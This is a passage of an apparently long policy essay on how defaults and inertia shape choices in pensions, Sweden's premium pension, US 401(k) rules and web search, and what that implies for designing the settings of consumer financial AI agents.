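When the six months ended, Roshan stopped the match and required everyone to say whether they wanted to keep saving. Forty-five per cent said yes. Of the 161 employees who had started at 0% with no match, only one had opted in during the first two pay periods, but 34% of those who made the final choice decided to save. So about a third of them had probably not firmly decided against saving when they did nothing.

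Employees who started at 5% were also 10 percentage points more likely to continue than those who started at 0%, and less likely to feel they had too little money to save. Using the account apparently changed what some of them wanted, which is a different effect from any of the six causes.

### Why $250 is enough

Economists can use pension records to estimate how large a switching cost would have to be to explain people's choices. The early estimates were implausibly large. Blumenstock and colleagues cite a calculation from DellaVigna's *Psychology and Economics* (2009) about a worker who earns $40,000 and whose employer offers a 50% match. She gives up $1,200 by staying at a default of 0%. If a switching cost is all that stops her, filling in a form must seem to her to cost at least that much. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2011), Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov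 estimated an average switching cost of around $2,000.

According to Choukhmane, these estimates were so high because they covered too short a period. Suppose two workers earn the same salary. One contributes nothing in her first year and 6% of her salary in her second, while the other contributes 3% in both years. If their employer matches half of contributions up to 6% of salary, both receive the same total match. After one year, the first worker's delay seems to have cost her a lot, but after two years it has cost her almost nothing.

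Many workers catch up in this way. At 34 firms that Choukhmane studied, the median worker hired just before automatic enrolment began had contributed nothing after a year, but by the end of the third year had contributed about as much in total as the median worker hired just after. Repeating the old calculation with three years of data would give a switching cost of roughly zero for the median worker.

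Choukhmane built a model in which workers can change their retirement contributions every quarter but incur a cost each time. They can put off saving without permanently losing the employer match, so a modest cost is enough to keep them at the default for a while. His published estimate of that cost is about $250.

The figure depends on the assumptions. Choukhmane, in the *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, gives a main estimate of $235, which falls to $179 if workers have a strong present bias (β = 0.5) and don't realise it. Estimates from other versions of the model range from $99 to $383. All of these are far below $2,000.

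The $250 covers more than the time spent filling in forms. It also includes paying attention, working out what to do and putting it off, because his data can't separate present bias from the rest. For someone who procrastinates, the effort alone might be equivalent to much less than $250.

In the same research, Choukhmane tested anchoring by examining 101 US plans that already enrolled workers automatically and then raised the default contribution. If the default acts as an anchor, raising it should lead everyone to choose a higher contribution. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain, should have a similar effect, because workers would no longer feel a contribution of 5% as a loss once the default was 6%.

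If people face a switching cost, raising the default contribution rate should lead some of them to contribute less. A worker who would like to contribute 1% may accept a default of 3% but switch to 1% when the default is 6%, because the gap is now large enough to justify the effort. As predicted, when plans raised the default by three percentage points, participation fell by about 1.5 points, and the share of workers contributing something, but less than the old default, rose by about 3 points.

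These movements suggest that anchoring and loss aversion are not the main reasons people stay in pension plans, but they are too small to show that nobody anchors on a default. Blumenstock and colleagues also find most forms of loss aversion hard to reconcile with their results, though they cannot rule out one version in which employees dislike any move away from their starting rate.

### What an "off" button removes

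Providers can point out that users are free to switch an agent off at any time. In the delay model, an easy off button makes a large difference if navigating the menu is all that stops people from leaving. When the effort of leaving falls from the equivalent of $50 to $1, the weekly loss at which a present-biased user switches the agent off falls from $12.50 to 25 cents, so she will act on almost any loss she notices.

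But if $49 of the $50 is the effort of deciding, the button lowers the threshold only to $12.25. Roshan's employees could stop saving by sending a text, which is close to an off button, but the 40-point gap remained after two months. How much a button helps with an AI agent depends on which of the five delegation defaults the user wants to change.

The reasons people leave defaults unchanged are most useful for explaining whether an agent is on. If a bank switched one on for all its customers, those who knew they didn't want it could refuse at once, as most German mini-jobbers did when they opted out of pension insurance with a one-page form. Customers who never noticed the agent, or who assumed the bank had judged it suitable for them, would keep it. Where agents are off by default, people can put off each step of setting one up.

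An off button does little to help people switch AI agents, because turning one off does not provide another. Switching takes a lot of thought and work. The user has to compare agents whose quality she can't easily judge, then reconnect her accounts and explain her preferences again. If the agent came with her phone, she may also take that as a sign that the phone's maker has checked it.

Turning an agent off is often the wrong way to change how much it may do without asking. The saver wants a limit of £200, and shutting down the agent would also stop everything else it does for her. To choose £200, she has to think about which transfers she would want to see before they go through, and few people have had any practice at that. This lack of practice may also make anchoring stronger here than in pensions. Workers have some idea of what 3% of their pay means to them, whereas £500 may be the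 only figure for an agent's limit that the saver has ever seen.

Of all the defaults, people are least likely to revisit the agent's aim. A reminder can help a saver remember a limit she once saw, but she never saw the rule her agent uses to rank savings accounts. If she found it, she would have to decide how much interest to give up for easier access to her money, which is much harder than pressing a button. Her weekly loss from a poor rule may also be small and invisible, so nothing prompts her to check it.

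When a user gives an AI authority with no end date, inattention and procrastination keep it in place, so an off button is useful only if something brings the user back to it. Regular reports could do that, but fewer than 3% of the people who received the Afghan text messages changed anything, which suggests the effect would be small. A report that showed what a different setting would have earned might do better, because the user would have less to work out.

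Users could read any of the five defaults as advice, and an off button does nothing to prevent this. A user who believes the provider chose £500 because it is a sensible limit has no reason to look for the button. Her belief may be reasonable, since the provider knows far more than she does about how its agent behaves and what goes wrong. It becomes a problem when the provider chose the setting for its own benefit, such as a ranking rule that favours products that earn it a commission.

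Roshan could remove this cause by holding a lottery in the open, but an agent's provider does choose the settings. The provider could still find out how much its users treat the settings as advice by telling a random half of new users why it chose each setting and whether it earns anything from that choice. If far fewer users in that half kept the commission-paying rule, many in the other half were probably following what they took to be a recommendation.

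## Default funds that change while savers stay put

People usually end up in a default fund without noticing. An employer or the state starts collecting contributions and offers a list of funds, and if someone doesn't pick one, their money goes into the fund the scheme has named, as happened with the new employees in Madrian and Shea's study.

A contribution rate of 3% means the same thing ten years later, but a default fund's manager can change what the fund holds, how much risk it takes and what it charges. An AI agent is more like the fund, since its provider can keep changing it after the user has installed it.

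### Sweden's campaign for choice

Workers in Sweden's state pension system have contributions of 18.5% of their pensionable income. Of this, 16 percentage points go to the "income pension", which mostly pays today's pensioners, and 2.5 go to the "premium pension", an investment account in the worker's own name. In 2000, savers could choose investments for these accounts for the first time, from about 450 funds. Money from people who made no choice went to a default fund run by AP7, a state body.

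The Swedish government did not want savers to end up in the default fund. According to its *Pilot study of possible structural changes* (2017), the agency in charge aimed "to get as many people as possible making an active choice". The agency sent every saver a catalogue of funds, and fund companies ran large advertising campaigns. Of the 4.4 million savers, 67% picked their own funds.

The advertising soon faded, and new savers mostly stopped choosing. Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More* reports that 18% of new participants chose their own funds in 2001, and by 2016 about 1% did. The campaign's end can't explain all of the decline, because later entrants were mostly young people and immigrants, who had less money at stake. Even among the people who had picked funds at the launch, almost 40%, or about 1.1 million, had never made another choice by 2017.

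Most people who chose their own funds would have done better in the default. In *Design Choices in Privatized Social-Security Systems*, Cronqvist and Thaler (2004) compared the default fund with the portfolios people chose over the first three years, when share prices fell sharply. The default lost 29.9%, and the average chosen portfolio lost 39.6%. The choosers had put nearly half their money in Swedish shares and paid average fees of 0.77% a year, against 0.17% in the default. Their most popular pick, a technology and health-care fund, had gained 534% in the five years before the launch and lost about 70% in the three years after.

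Three years that include a technology crash are a harsh test for people who had just bought technology shares, but longer-term results also favor the default. European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden’s premium pension system outperform AP7* reports official figures showing that only 13% of people who chose their own funds have beaten the default over the long term, although about half did in 2025. Those who switched funds most often earned the least on average. However, part of the default's lead came from investing with borrowed money for much of the period.

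### A default that began to borrow

The default fund of 2000 and the one that savers held a decade later had little in common except their manager.

| | Default fund at the launch | Default fund from 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | At least match the average of the other funds, at lower risk | Take account of the saver's income pension when setting risk |
| Exposure to shares | Part of a mix that also held hedge funds and private equity | 125% of the saver's money until age 55, then falling |
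| Can people who left come back? | No | Yes |

An exposure of 125% means that for every 100 kronor a saver has in the fund, she gains or loses as if she owned 125 kronor of shares. Before the cost of borrowing, she gains about 25% if share prices rise by 20%, and loses about half her money if they fall by 40%. The rules allowed AP7 to go as high as 150%. AP7 got the extra exposure through total return swaps, contracts that pay the return on shares without the fund having to buy them, according to the magazine portfolio institutional.

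In *When Nudges Are Forever* (2018), Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu studied every choice and later trade that Sweden's 7.3 million premium pension savers made from 2000 to 2016. *The lasting impact of pension nudges* (2018), an article about their research, reports that about 300 in every million people moved out of the default after these changes. That would be roughly 1,300 of the 4.2 million people in the fund. Anyone who disliked the borrowing could have switched to a fund almost identical to the old default.

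Many savers left the default at some point over 16 years, but hardly any seem to have left because it had become riskier. The Decision Lab's *How default retirement funds enact long-lasting financial changes* reports that 27.4% of savers who started in the default later left it, while only 2.9% of those who started with their own funds moved into it. The second figure is low partly because the rules banned that move until 2009.

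Cronqvist and colleagues doubt that informed citizens would choose a fund with 50% leverage, and think that people who want one should have to ask for it. The best argument for the borrowing is that the premium pension is only a small part of the state pension. It receives 2.5 of the 18.5 points, so even at 125% exposure a young saver has the equivalent of only about 17% of her state pension contributions in shares. The other 16 points go to the income pension, which does not depend on share prices in the same way. On that view, a fund that looks reckless by itself could be sensible for someone with decades until retirement.

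I find it hard to fault the savers' results so far, but good returns in a rising market are weak evidence that they took the right amount of risk.

The law also never specified how much risk the default fund should take, so AP7 had to decide. The Swedish Government's pilot study argued that politicians should make such a major decision, because saving in the premium pension is compulsory.

### Advisers, frauds and a market with nobody in charge

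From 2005, firms known as premium pension advisers offered to choose funds for savers. A saver paid a fee and gave the firm power of attorney, and the firm logged in and switched her funds. These firms are probably the closest precedent for a financial AI agent, because their customers also wanted someone else to make the decisions and carry them out.

In 2011 the Swedish Pensions Agency stopped firms from switching funds in bulk. According to the Swedish Government study, the large advisers, which had charged for choosing among other companies' funds, responded by moving their clients into their own. These funds were created specially for the premium pension and often sold aggressively by phone. About 600,000 people were still using advisers in 2015.

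Some fund companies did worse than charge high fees. Falcon Funds, a Maltese firm, acquired savers partly by hacking their electronic identities, then put their money into opaque securities so that it could be used as private venture capital. When the pilot study came out, 1.2 billion kronor was still missing. Most of the roughly 22,000 victims had never switched funds before. The authorities removed four more companies on similar suspicions.

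In January 2017, newspapers reported self-serving deals by executives at another company, Allra. At the time, 123,217 people held its funds, and 1.4% of them sold in the following week. Allra's auditor, Deloitte, reported the company to the authorities in March and then resigned. A month after Deloitte's report, 32% of the savers had left. The bad publicity did eventually lead some people to leave, but about two-thirds stayed, even though the scandal was far more visible than a change in a fund's borrowing.

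The system's designers had expected informed savers to drive out bad funds. Any fund that met EU rules could join, half of the funds were outside Swedish supervision, and no single body was responsible for the whole market. The pilot study concluded from years of leaflets and guidance that "you cannot inform people who are not interested".

Sweden has since stopped relying on savers to police the market. In 2022 it gave a new Swedish Fund Selection Agency the job of replacing the open market, one fund category at a time, with funds the agency picks by competitive tender. By law, the agency must buy funds that are suitable, controllable, sustainable, cost-efficient and of high quality. According to the Swedish Pensions Agency, the Fund Selection Agency's board must act in savers' interests, and the government cannot overrule its decisions on which funds to offer.

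The Swedish Fund Selection Agency's largest tender, for global share funds, drew 99 bids and cut the number on offer from 45 to 14, the trade magazine IPE reports. In one category of index funds, the average fee fell by 70%, from 0.129% to 0.039% a year, according to the agency's *Procurement report*. That is worth about 130 kronor a year to the average saver in the category, though some savers will not pay less. IPE reports that the agency has also barred borrowing in the US and North American share funds it is buying. Swedes who pick one of those funds will therefore not get the leverage that those who pick nothing get automatically.

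The reform also uses inertia. When a fund loses a tender, its savers' money goes to the winners, even if the savers chose that fund deliberately.

### The American rules on default funds

American employers once favoured very safe default funds, often money market funds, partly because they feared lawsuits if a default lost money. After Congress encouraged automatic enrolment in 2006, the Department of Labor issued rules in 2007 on "qualified default investment alternatives". Under these rules, an employer that uses an approved type of default is not liable simply because the investment falls in value, but it must still choose the fund prudently and monitor it.

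The approved long-term default investments are funds that adjust to a worker's age, balanced funds that mix shares and bonds, and professionally managed accounts. A money market fund qualifies only for a worker's first 120 days. Workers must receive notice in advance and every year, and must be able to move their money at least once a quarter.

Target-date funds became the usual default. A worker who expects to retire around 2060 gets a 2060 fund, which might hold 90% shares now and move gradually towards bonds as the date approaches. This schedule, called the fund's glide path, corrects a weakness of defaults, because a saver who never looks at her account still gets a mix that changes with her age.

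Employers usually rely on an outside company to run the plan, and that company often sells its own funds. Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2016) found in *It Pays to Set the Menu* that these companies favour their own funds on the list that workers see. Plans were less likely to drop the provider's funds than other companies' funds, and the difference was largest among funds that had performed badly.

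Pool and colleagues found that the provider's worst-performing funds that stayed on the menu went on to trail by almost 4% a year after adjusting for risk, so providers do not seem to have kept them because they knew the funds would recover. Workers did not avoid these funds enough to cancel out the provider's bias. The study covers whole menus, not only defaults, but people who never chose a fund seem even less likely to correct for this favouritism. Providers of automated services are also tempted to favour their own products, as a US case about the cash held by Schwab's robo-adviser showed.

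### Private assets in funds that nobody picked

In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to make it easier for 401(k) plans to hold property, cryptocurrency and private assets such as stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange. The Department of Labor proposed a rule in March 2026, and *The Labor Department’s Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026) reports that the final version reached the White House for review on 5 November. Its text was not yet public.

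The proposal would give employers a safe harbour, or legal protection, if they consider six factors before adding such an investment: performance, fees, liquidity (how easily it can be sold), valuation, benchmarks and complexity. Financial planners and asset managers disagreed over the proposal in their public comments (Sagalow, 2026, *CFPs, asset managers spar over DOL's 401(k) rule*).

Few workers are likely to seek out private equity on an investment menu. It could reach far more of them through target-date funds, and large asset managers have already spent two years building private-asset portions for those funds. If a worker has $50,000 in a target-date fund that her employer chose, and the manager moves 10% of it into private equity, she then has, without doing anything, $5,000 in assets that are hard to sell and whose price is an estimate.

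A saver might gain if her default fund adds private assets. Randall (2026) reports in *Private market allocations in 401(k) plans can lift retirement outcomes* that private equity raised retirement wealth by 13% in modelling by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. The institute also warned that the design of the glide path may matter more. Antonelli (2026) defends the safe harbour in the Fortune article *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?*, arguing that it gives employers a clearer legal footing for judging these investments.

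The historical evidence is much less settled than a single figure of 13% makes it look. GAO's *401(k) Plan Investments*, a November 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, reviewed research on private equity funds and found no consensus on whether they beat listed shares. Some papers found they did, by widely varying amounts, and others found they did worse after accounting for risk or fees. Researchers also disagree about what to compare the funds with. GAO found, too, that little is known about how much private equity 401(k) plans already hold.

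Employers are interested in alternative investments but are not rushing to add them. *Alternatives gain traction in 401(k) plans as DOL rules open the door* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey in which 44% wanted to know more about adding them. For now, if a saver never chose her fund, her employer and its fund manager will decide whether she owns private assets, and the new rule could make it legally safer for them to include those assets.

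### Following the rule and changing the rule

A target-date fund that sells shares as a worker ages is following the plan set out when she joined. AP7's borrowing, by contrast, changed how much risk the default was supposed to take. A saver who accepted the original fund in 2000 had chosen lower risk than the average. If she stayed put in 2010, she held a fund with a different intended level of risk, and AP7 could not tell from her silence whether she approved of the change or had never heard of it.

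US law makes a similar distinction. When an employer replaces a fund that a worker chose, it can treat her silence as a decision to accept the replacement, but only if it gives notice and the new fund is reasonably similar in risk and return. A switch from one global index fund to another would probably meet that test, but a switch that added 50% leverage probably would not.

Fees can also change after savers join a fund. Chile began auctioning its new pension savers in 2008, and the provider that bid the lowest fee received every new saver for two years. After 18 months, savers could leave and the provider could raise its fee. The Swedish Government's pilot study reports that the auctions lowered prices, but 80% of savers stayed with their original provider and paid more than they needed to, even though the product was standardised.

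The hypothetical saver's agent could change in both ways. If it moves her £8,000 because a different bank now pays more, it is following the instruction she accepted. If an update changes how it judges "best return", so that it starts locking her money away for a year or favouring banks that pay its provider, she has a different agent under the same name. Her transfer limit would still be £500, and a list of completed transfers might not reveal the change, because each transfer could look reasonable by itself. It is harder to decide whether her earlier acceptance counts as consent to the new version than whether she accepted the first one.

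### Someone to answer for the default

It can still be sensible to stay in a default fund. NEST, the pension provider that the UK government set up for automatic enrolment, has 98% of its savings in the default, and its trustee has a legal duty to run the scheme in members' interests. A member who knows nothing about investing can leave it to people who do, and she is protected even if she never reads her statements.

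People manage other people's money differently when they can be held responsible for the results. Fear of lawsuits is the main reason American employers have kept private assets out of their retirement plans. The same fear once led them to choose money market funds that were too cautious for young workers, so liability can also make defaults worse. The 2007 rules addressed this by protecting employers from liability for ordinary market losses while leaving them responsible for careless choices. The private-asset rule could strike the same balance, but that depends on how demanding its six factors turn out to be.

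An American employer acts as an intermediary between its workers and the fund company, and can replace the company. Someone who installs an AI agent on her phone has no such intermediary. The agent's provider sets the default goal and risk level, decides when to change them, and may profit from the result. The law could hold the provider responsible for those settings, as it does a trustee, but it would have to address the conflict of interest that Pool and colleagues found in fund menus. A bank that supplied the agent would also have a conflict of interest over its customers' idle deposits.

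A public body could instead choose default agents by tender, as Sweden now does with funds. The slow pace of tenders would be a problem. Four years after Sweden decided on its reform, IPE (2026) reported that the agency was planning its 14th tender, and an AI agent may change several times while officials are still comparing bids. The body would need to approve later changes as well as the original product, or at least be able to reverse them.

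Whoever manages a default also needs to know its purpose. AP7 was a public body with a clear duty to savers, but it still had to work out for itself how much risk they should bear. It could at least assume that every saver also had an income pension. An AI agent that sees one bank account may not know whether the £8,000 in it is a small part of the saver's wealth or all of it.

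## Asking people to choose for themselves

If an agent doesn't know whether the saver's £8,000 is most of what she owns, it could ask her. An active choice design, which has no default, would require the agent to ask. Car insurance in the US works roughly like this. Drivers usually can't register a car without insurance, as Carroll, Choi and colleagues point out in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), but the government doesn't pick a policy for them.

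Other designs look similar but let people avoid the decision. Under opt-in, a worker who ignores the form has in effect said no. Quick Enrollment, which Beshears and colleagues tested at two large employers, was a form with the contribution rate and investments already filled in, so workers only had to tick a box. It raised participation among workers not already in the plan by 10 to 20 percentage points. It worked equally well with a rate of 2%, 3% or 4%, so many who ticked the box probably hadn't thought hard about the number. A recommendation suggests an answer without requiring one. The US Army, for example, emailed soldiers to say that many others like them started by saving at least a certain percentage of their pay.

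The page where the saver pressed "accept" was closest to Quick Enrollment, because the provider had filled in every answer and she only had to agree.

### A form due within thirty days

The best field evidence on active choice comes from a large American financial company that used it by accident. Until November 1997, every new full-time employee had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan, even if the answer was no. Only about 5% ignored the form, though there was no penalty for doing so. Carroll and colleagues think most people returned it because it came in the same packet as legally required tax and employment forms. Human resources staff also followed up on missing forms.

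The company then moved its pension administration from paper to telephone. New employees got a number to call if they wanted to join the plan, which made it an ordinary opt-in plan. Carroll and colleagues compared 2,231 people hired between January and July 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998. They counted only those who stayed for at least about a year and a half.

After three months, 69% of the people who had to return the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to phone. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. After nine months, the form group was saving an average of 4.8% of pay and the phone group 3.6%, including people who saved nothing. The phone group took more than 33 months to reach 4.8%.

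So the form mostly made people act sooner than they otherwise would have. That can still matter a lot to someone who changes jobs every three years, since under opt-in she might spend most of each job catching up. The gains went to people with small pensions. Among the top quarter of savers, balances relative to pay were nearly identical in the two groups.

A deadline might lead people to tick any box just to finish the form. Carroll and colleagues tested for this by checking how well pay, age, sex and marital status predicted the contribution rate people chose. If the deadline had made choices more random, these facts should have predicted them less well, but they predicted them slightly better. Carroll and colleagues admit that the test isn't conclusive, because people who think carefully also use private knowledge that employers don't record.

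The comparison has other weaknesses. The company also introduced pension loans and new funds in November 1997, though these should have narrowed the gap by making the plan more attractive to the second group. Employees who said no in 1997 expected to wait until January for another chance, which may have pushed some into saying yes. That could explain a gap in the first year, but not one that lasted three years. Carroll and colleagues could not separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of using paper.

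The question was also easy. The company added at least 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 5% of pay, and much more in profitable years. Few employees had a good reason to refuse, and most probably knew it. Choosing investments is harder, and Carroll and colleagues recommend a default for it. They suggest a web page where a new employee must type in a contribution rate, while the money goes into a standard fund unless she clicks to change it. The losses of Swedes who picked their own funds in 2000 support using a default for investments.

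The US Army tested active choice in 2016 on soldiers who got no matching contribution. At Fort Bragg, new arrivals had to answer "enrol", "don't enrol" or "already enrolled" on a form. At Fort Lewis, staff asked soldiers at an arrival meeting to raise their hands if they wanted to save, then took those who did to computers to sign up. Patterson and Skimmyhorn (2020) estimate in *How do Behavioral Approaches to Increase Savings Compare?* that this raised participation by 10.7 percentage points after six months, roughly doubling it. The Army's emails raised it by less than one point.

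The later journal version, *How Do Behavioral Approaches to Increase Savings Compare?*, reports that active choice has about 10 times the effect of messages, and automatic enrolment about 100 times. Active choice is therefore a fairly weak way to get as many people as possible to save, but that doesn't count against it if the aim is to find out what they want.

The procedure at Fort Lewis was not quite active choice, because a soldier could keep his hand down without stating a decision. He also decided in front of everyone else in the room. The estimate combines results from the two bases, so some of the effect may come from social pressure or from having a computer next door.

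Patterson and Skimmyhorn also found that active choice had a larger effect on soldiers with some college education, while automatic enrolment had a larger effect on those without. Requiring people to choose may work best when they already have some idea of the answer.

Requiring people to answer seems to matter more than asking them the question. Carroll and colleagues looked at a survey that another company had sent to 1,503 employees who were not in its pension plan, asking among other things when they intended to join. Of the 123 who replied, 3.3% joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who never replied.

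### Choosing before and after a trial

Making people choose reveals what they want only if they know something about the options. Web search is the closest digital case, because regulators have already tried making people choose there. In the European Union, Google has had to show Android users a choice screen, a list of search engines from which they pick one. This has changed market shares very little.

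Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment that helps to explain why. They recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer, nearly all of them with Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. The final sample had 1,461 people, who were younger and better educated than American adults in general. The team randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

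| What the Google users got | Bing's share of their searches afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated instructions about bookmarks | 1% |
| A required choice of search engine, with help to set it up | 2.5% |
| An offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then the same required choice | 22% |
| An offer of $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then no further instructions | 40% |

When Google users simply had to choose a search engine, 1.2% picked Bing. Of the few people who started with Bing, 14% picked Google. If every device had a choice screen, the market leader, Google, might well end up with more users.

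People who had tried Bing were much more likely to choose it when asked the same question. Of those who switched in return for payment, 33% kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose. The figure would be lower for Google users as a whole, because these people had been willing to try Bing. But the table covers everyone who was offered payment, including those who turned it down, and Bing's share among them was still about nine times its share among people who had to choose without a trial.

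When asked why they had stayed, 66% said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57% that they had got used to it. Only the first answer is clearly about learning how good Bing is, because people can also get used to a worse product, as many did with their old bank account.

Of the people offered $10 to switch their default search engine to Bing for two days, 81% accepted, and two months later Bing still had 46% of their searches. When the team asked some of those who had stayed why, 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. Market share alone does not distinguish between these two groups.

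Allcott and colleagues used the results to model several policies. A choice screen in new Chrome browsers would raise Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. The most promising policy was to start everyone on Bing and show a choice screen later. This would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

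People learn from a trial only about the things they can see. The researchers secretly reversed Bing's results for some of the people they paid, putting the least relevant first. These people's opinion of Bing improved much less than other people's, so they had noticed something. Yet Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, although the true fall could be as large as 9 points.

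A choice screen for AI agents would probably have the same problem as one for search engines. Someone setting up a new phone would see a list of agents she had never used and pick the name she knew. A trial would help less than it does in search, because the people in the experiment made about 11 searches a day, while the saver may move her savings once or twice a year. After two weeks she would know whether the agent was pleasant to use, but not whether it ranked savings accounts fairly. The agent could make the trial more informative by listing the transfers it would have made over the past year and what each would have earned.

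### People who would rather not choose

The saver may have installed an agent because she didn't want to answer questions about savings accounts. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, argues that many people would like an institution they trust to make health or retirement decisions for them, and might pay a good deal for it. Making them choose overrides that wish. Sunstein calls it "choice-requiring paternalism" to ask someone who would rather not be asked, although people often treat asking as the neutral alternative to paternalism. He writes in *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy?* (2016) that nanny states forbid people from choosing and "also forbid people from choosing not to choose".

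Sunstein thinks the choice between asking people and setting a default depends mostly on how much effort the decision takes and how much harm a mistake would do. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (2014), he favours a default where the subject is complex and unfamiliar, and is more open to asking where people understand the subject and their situations differ.

The person who designs the question can easily overlook the first of those costs. Patterson and Skimmyhorn put the cost of active choice at $1.20 per soldier, by dividing one hour of a $30-an-hour briefer's time among 25 people. That figure covers what the Army pays but not the soldiers' time. If the briefing took up an hour the soldiers could otherwise have used, and each valued that hour at $15, the full cost would be $16.20 per soldier.

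One reply to Sunstein is that delegating should itself be a choice. People who want the agent to decide can say so in a few seconds. If the provider never asks, it can't tell them apart from people who would object if they knew. Sunstein accepts much of this. In *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (2017), he describes "simplified active choosing", in which people are asked to choose but can answer by taking the default. A set-up page could do this with a button marked "decide for me".

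This seems a good compromise, but if the button is large and green while the other answers are in a menu, the page works like Quick Enrollment again. Sunstein's delegators also trust the institution that decides for them, whereas the saver may be delegating to a company that earns commission from banks. The button should show who will decide and what they earn from it.

She also can't delegate everything. A provider doesn't know that her boiler is failing or that she is saving for a deposit, though it may know far more than she does about interest rates. If she presses "decide for me" when the agent asks what the money is for, the agent can only guess.

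### Three questions for the saver

During a short set-up, the saver could answer questions about what the money is for, how much of it she could bear to lose, and when the agent should check with her first. The wording of the questions would heavily affect how useful her answers are.

Suppose an agent asks a saver what her £8,000 is for. Easy-access accounts pay 4% and accounts that lock money away for a year pay 4.5%, so locking it away would earn her an extra £40. That is a poor deal if the money is her emergency fund and a good one if she won't touch it for years, so the agent can use her answer to rule out accounts. But if the agent offers her "safety", "balance" and "growth", she can pick the middle one without thinking and reveal almost nothing. It would be harder to answer without thinking if the agent asked whether she would give up withdrawals for a year to earn the extra £40.

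**What is the most you could bear to lose?** Her answer shows whether the agent may invest at all. If she types £400, and the agent plans for a 40% fall in share prices, it can put £1,000 into shares and must keep the other £7,000 in cash. Few people have a figure in mind. In a hurry, she might type zero, which could keep retirement money in cash for decades. If the agent offers a slider, she might not move it, and its starting position would then be a default. The agent could show her that £400 means £1,000 in shares and let her change the figure. It should also explain that the figure covers only falls in the market, since she presumably wants to lose nothing to fraud or the agent's mistakes.

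The case for a well-chosen default is stronger for this question than for the other two. The saver knows what her money is for, but she may not know much about risk. Carroll and colleagues give the same reason for wanting a default for pension funds.

**When should I ask you first?** She could answer by lowering the £500 limit to £200, which suits her better. A monthly limit would protect her more, though, because a limit on single transfers doesn't cap how many the agent can make. The agent could also ask about a specific case, such as whether to move all £8,000 to a bank she has never used that pays a higher rate, or check with her first. A user who wants to finish will choose whichever answer seems likely to cause the least bother, probably "don't ask". One who chooses "always ask" will get so many approval prompts that she may stop reading them.

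The agent doesn't have to ask all these questions on the first day. People setting up an app want to finish quickly, and the third question is much easier to think about when a real transfer is waiting. Until then, the agent could watch the account without moving any money.

A provider can find out how many people are clicking without reading by shuffling the order of the answers. If many users pick whatever comes first, the provider can't learn much about their goals from their answers. In their surveys, Allcott and colleagues randomly flipped the order of the answers and included an instruction to pick a particular one, which 96% of Google users followed. But those were paid survey-takers, and people installing a free app may read less carefully.

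### Asking again each year

The saver's answers will go out of date. She might call the £8,000 her emergency fund this year and have a separate one by next year. If nobody asks again, her first answer could determine how the account is managed for a very long time. At the company that used the 30-day form, hardly anyone left the plan after joining, and many of the Swedes who picked their own funds never chose again. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of search users never reconsider their search engine.

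Carroll and colleagues suggest that employers make workers outside the pension plan decide again each year whether to join, when they pick their health insurance. The yearly choice is meant for people whose inaction leaves them with no savings. With an AI agent, asking again matters more for people who said yes, because their agent keeps acting on the old answer.

People do answer differently the second time, as some of Roshan's employees did when they had to say whether they wanted to save. In the search experiment, using Bing for two weeks changed people's choices far more than the wording of any question could. A saver knows least about her agent at set-up, so if a provider could ask her only once, it should probably wait a few months. Neither experiment repeated its question year after year, so they don't show how soon people would start to click through it without thinking.

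Sunstein's two costs give a rough way to decide whether the yearly question is worth asking. Suppose answering takes a saver five minutes and she values her time at £15 an hour, so each answer costs her £1.25. If a wrong setting loses people £40 a year, the question is worth asking in the first year if more than about one user in 32 corrects such a mistake. At Roshan, the correction rate with the plain text reminder was just below that threshold. With the offer to do the sums, it was well above it, though the calls took more of people's time. The yearly question should therefore come with the figures worked out.

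The provider also has to decide what happens if she doesn't reply. Even the company with the 30-day form had a hidden default, because it left the 5% who never returned the form out of the plan. If the agent carries on as before, the yearly question is only a reminder. If it shuts down, her rent may go unpaid. It could instead keep paying her existing bills but not open new accounts or make new investments until she answers.

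## Whether AI agents end inertia or move it

A yearly question only works if the saver answers it. Optimists about AI agents think she will rarely need to, because the agent will do the comparing and switching she never gets round to. Mills expects that well-designed agents could get people good results without having to learn more about finance or give their finances constant attention. Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, wrote *Who Does the Agent Work For?* to warn bank executives. He calls friction "the silent protector of banking relationships" and expects agents to remove it.

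For agents to end inertia in this way, five things have to be true:

1. People lose money because comparing and switching take attention.
2. An agent can do this work cheaply.
3. Defaults and presentation don't sway the agent.
4. People choose a good agent and replace it when a better one comes along.
5. Firms don't respond in ways that cancel the gain.

The argument is strongest on attention and cost. It is weakest on whether people will replace an agent that has fallen behind.

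### What inattention costs

Mills finds that switching is low in several UK markets. If all the £300bn in low-interest accounts earned three percentage points more, as the saver's £8,000 did, savers would gain £9bn a year. The real gain would be smaller, because banks could not pay everyone their best rate. If The Investor is right that most of the money is in small forgotten accounts, the problem is less alarming, but the case for agents is stronger. Earning an extra £6 a year on £200 isn't worth an hour of a person's time, but an agent could move the money in the background.

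Inattention is only one reason people stay with the financial products they have. In the survey for the Mills Review, 32% of UK adults had shopped around for a savings account, opened one or switched in the past year, and 37% had done the same for vehicle insurance. Many people are already looking, and some of the rest may have good reasons to stay. Mills also reports that among people with at least £10,000 they could invest, 61% keep three-quarters or more of it in cash. An agent that compares interest rates won't get them to invest if they are afraid of losing money.

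### Cheap work, if the bank lets the agent in

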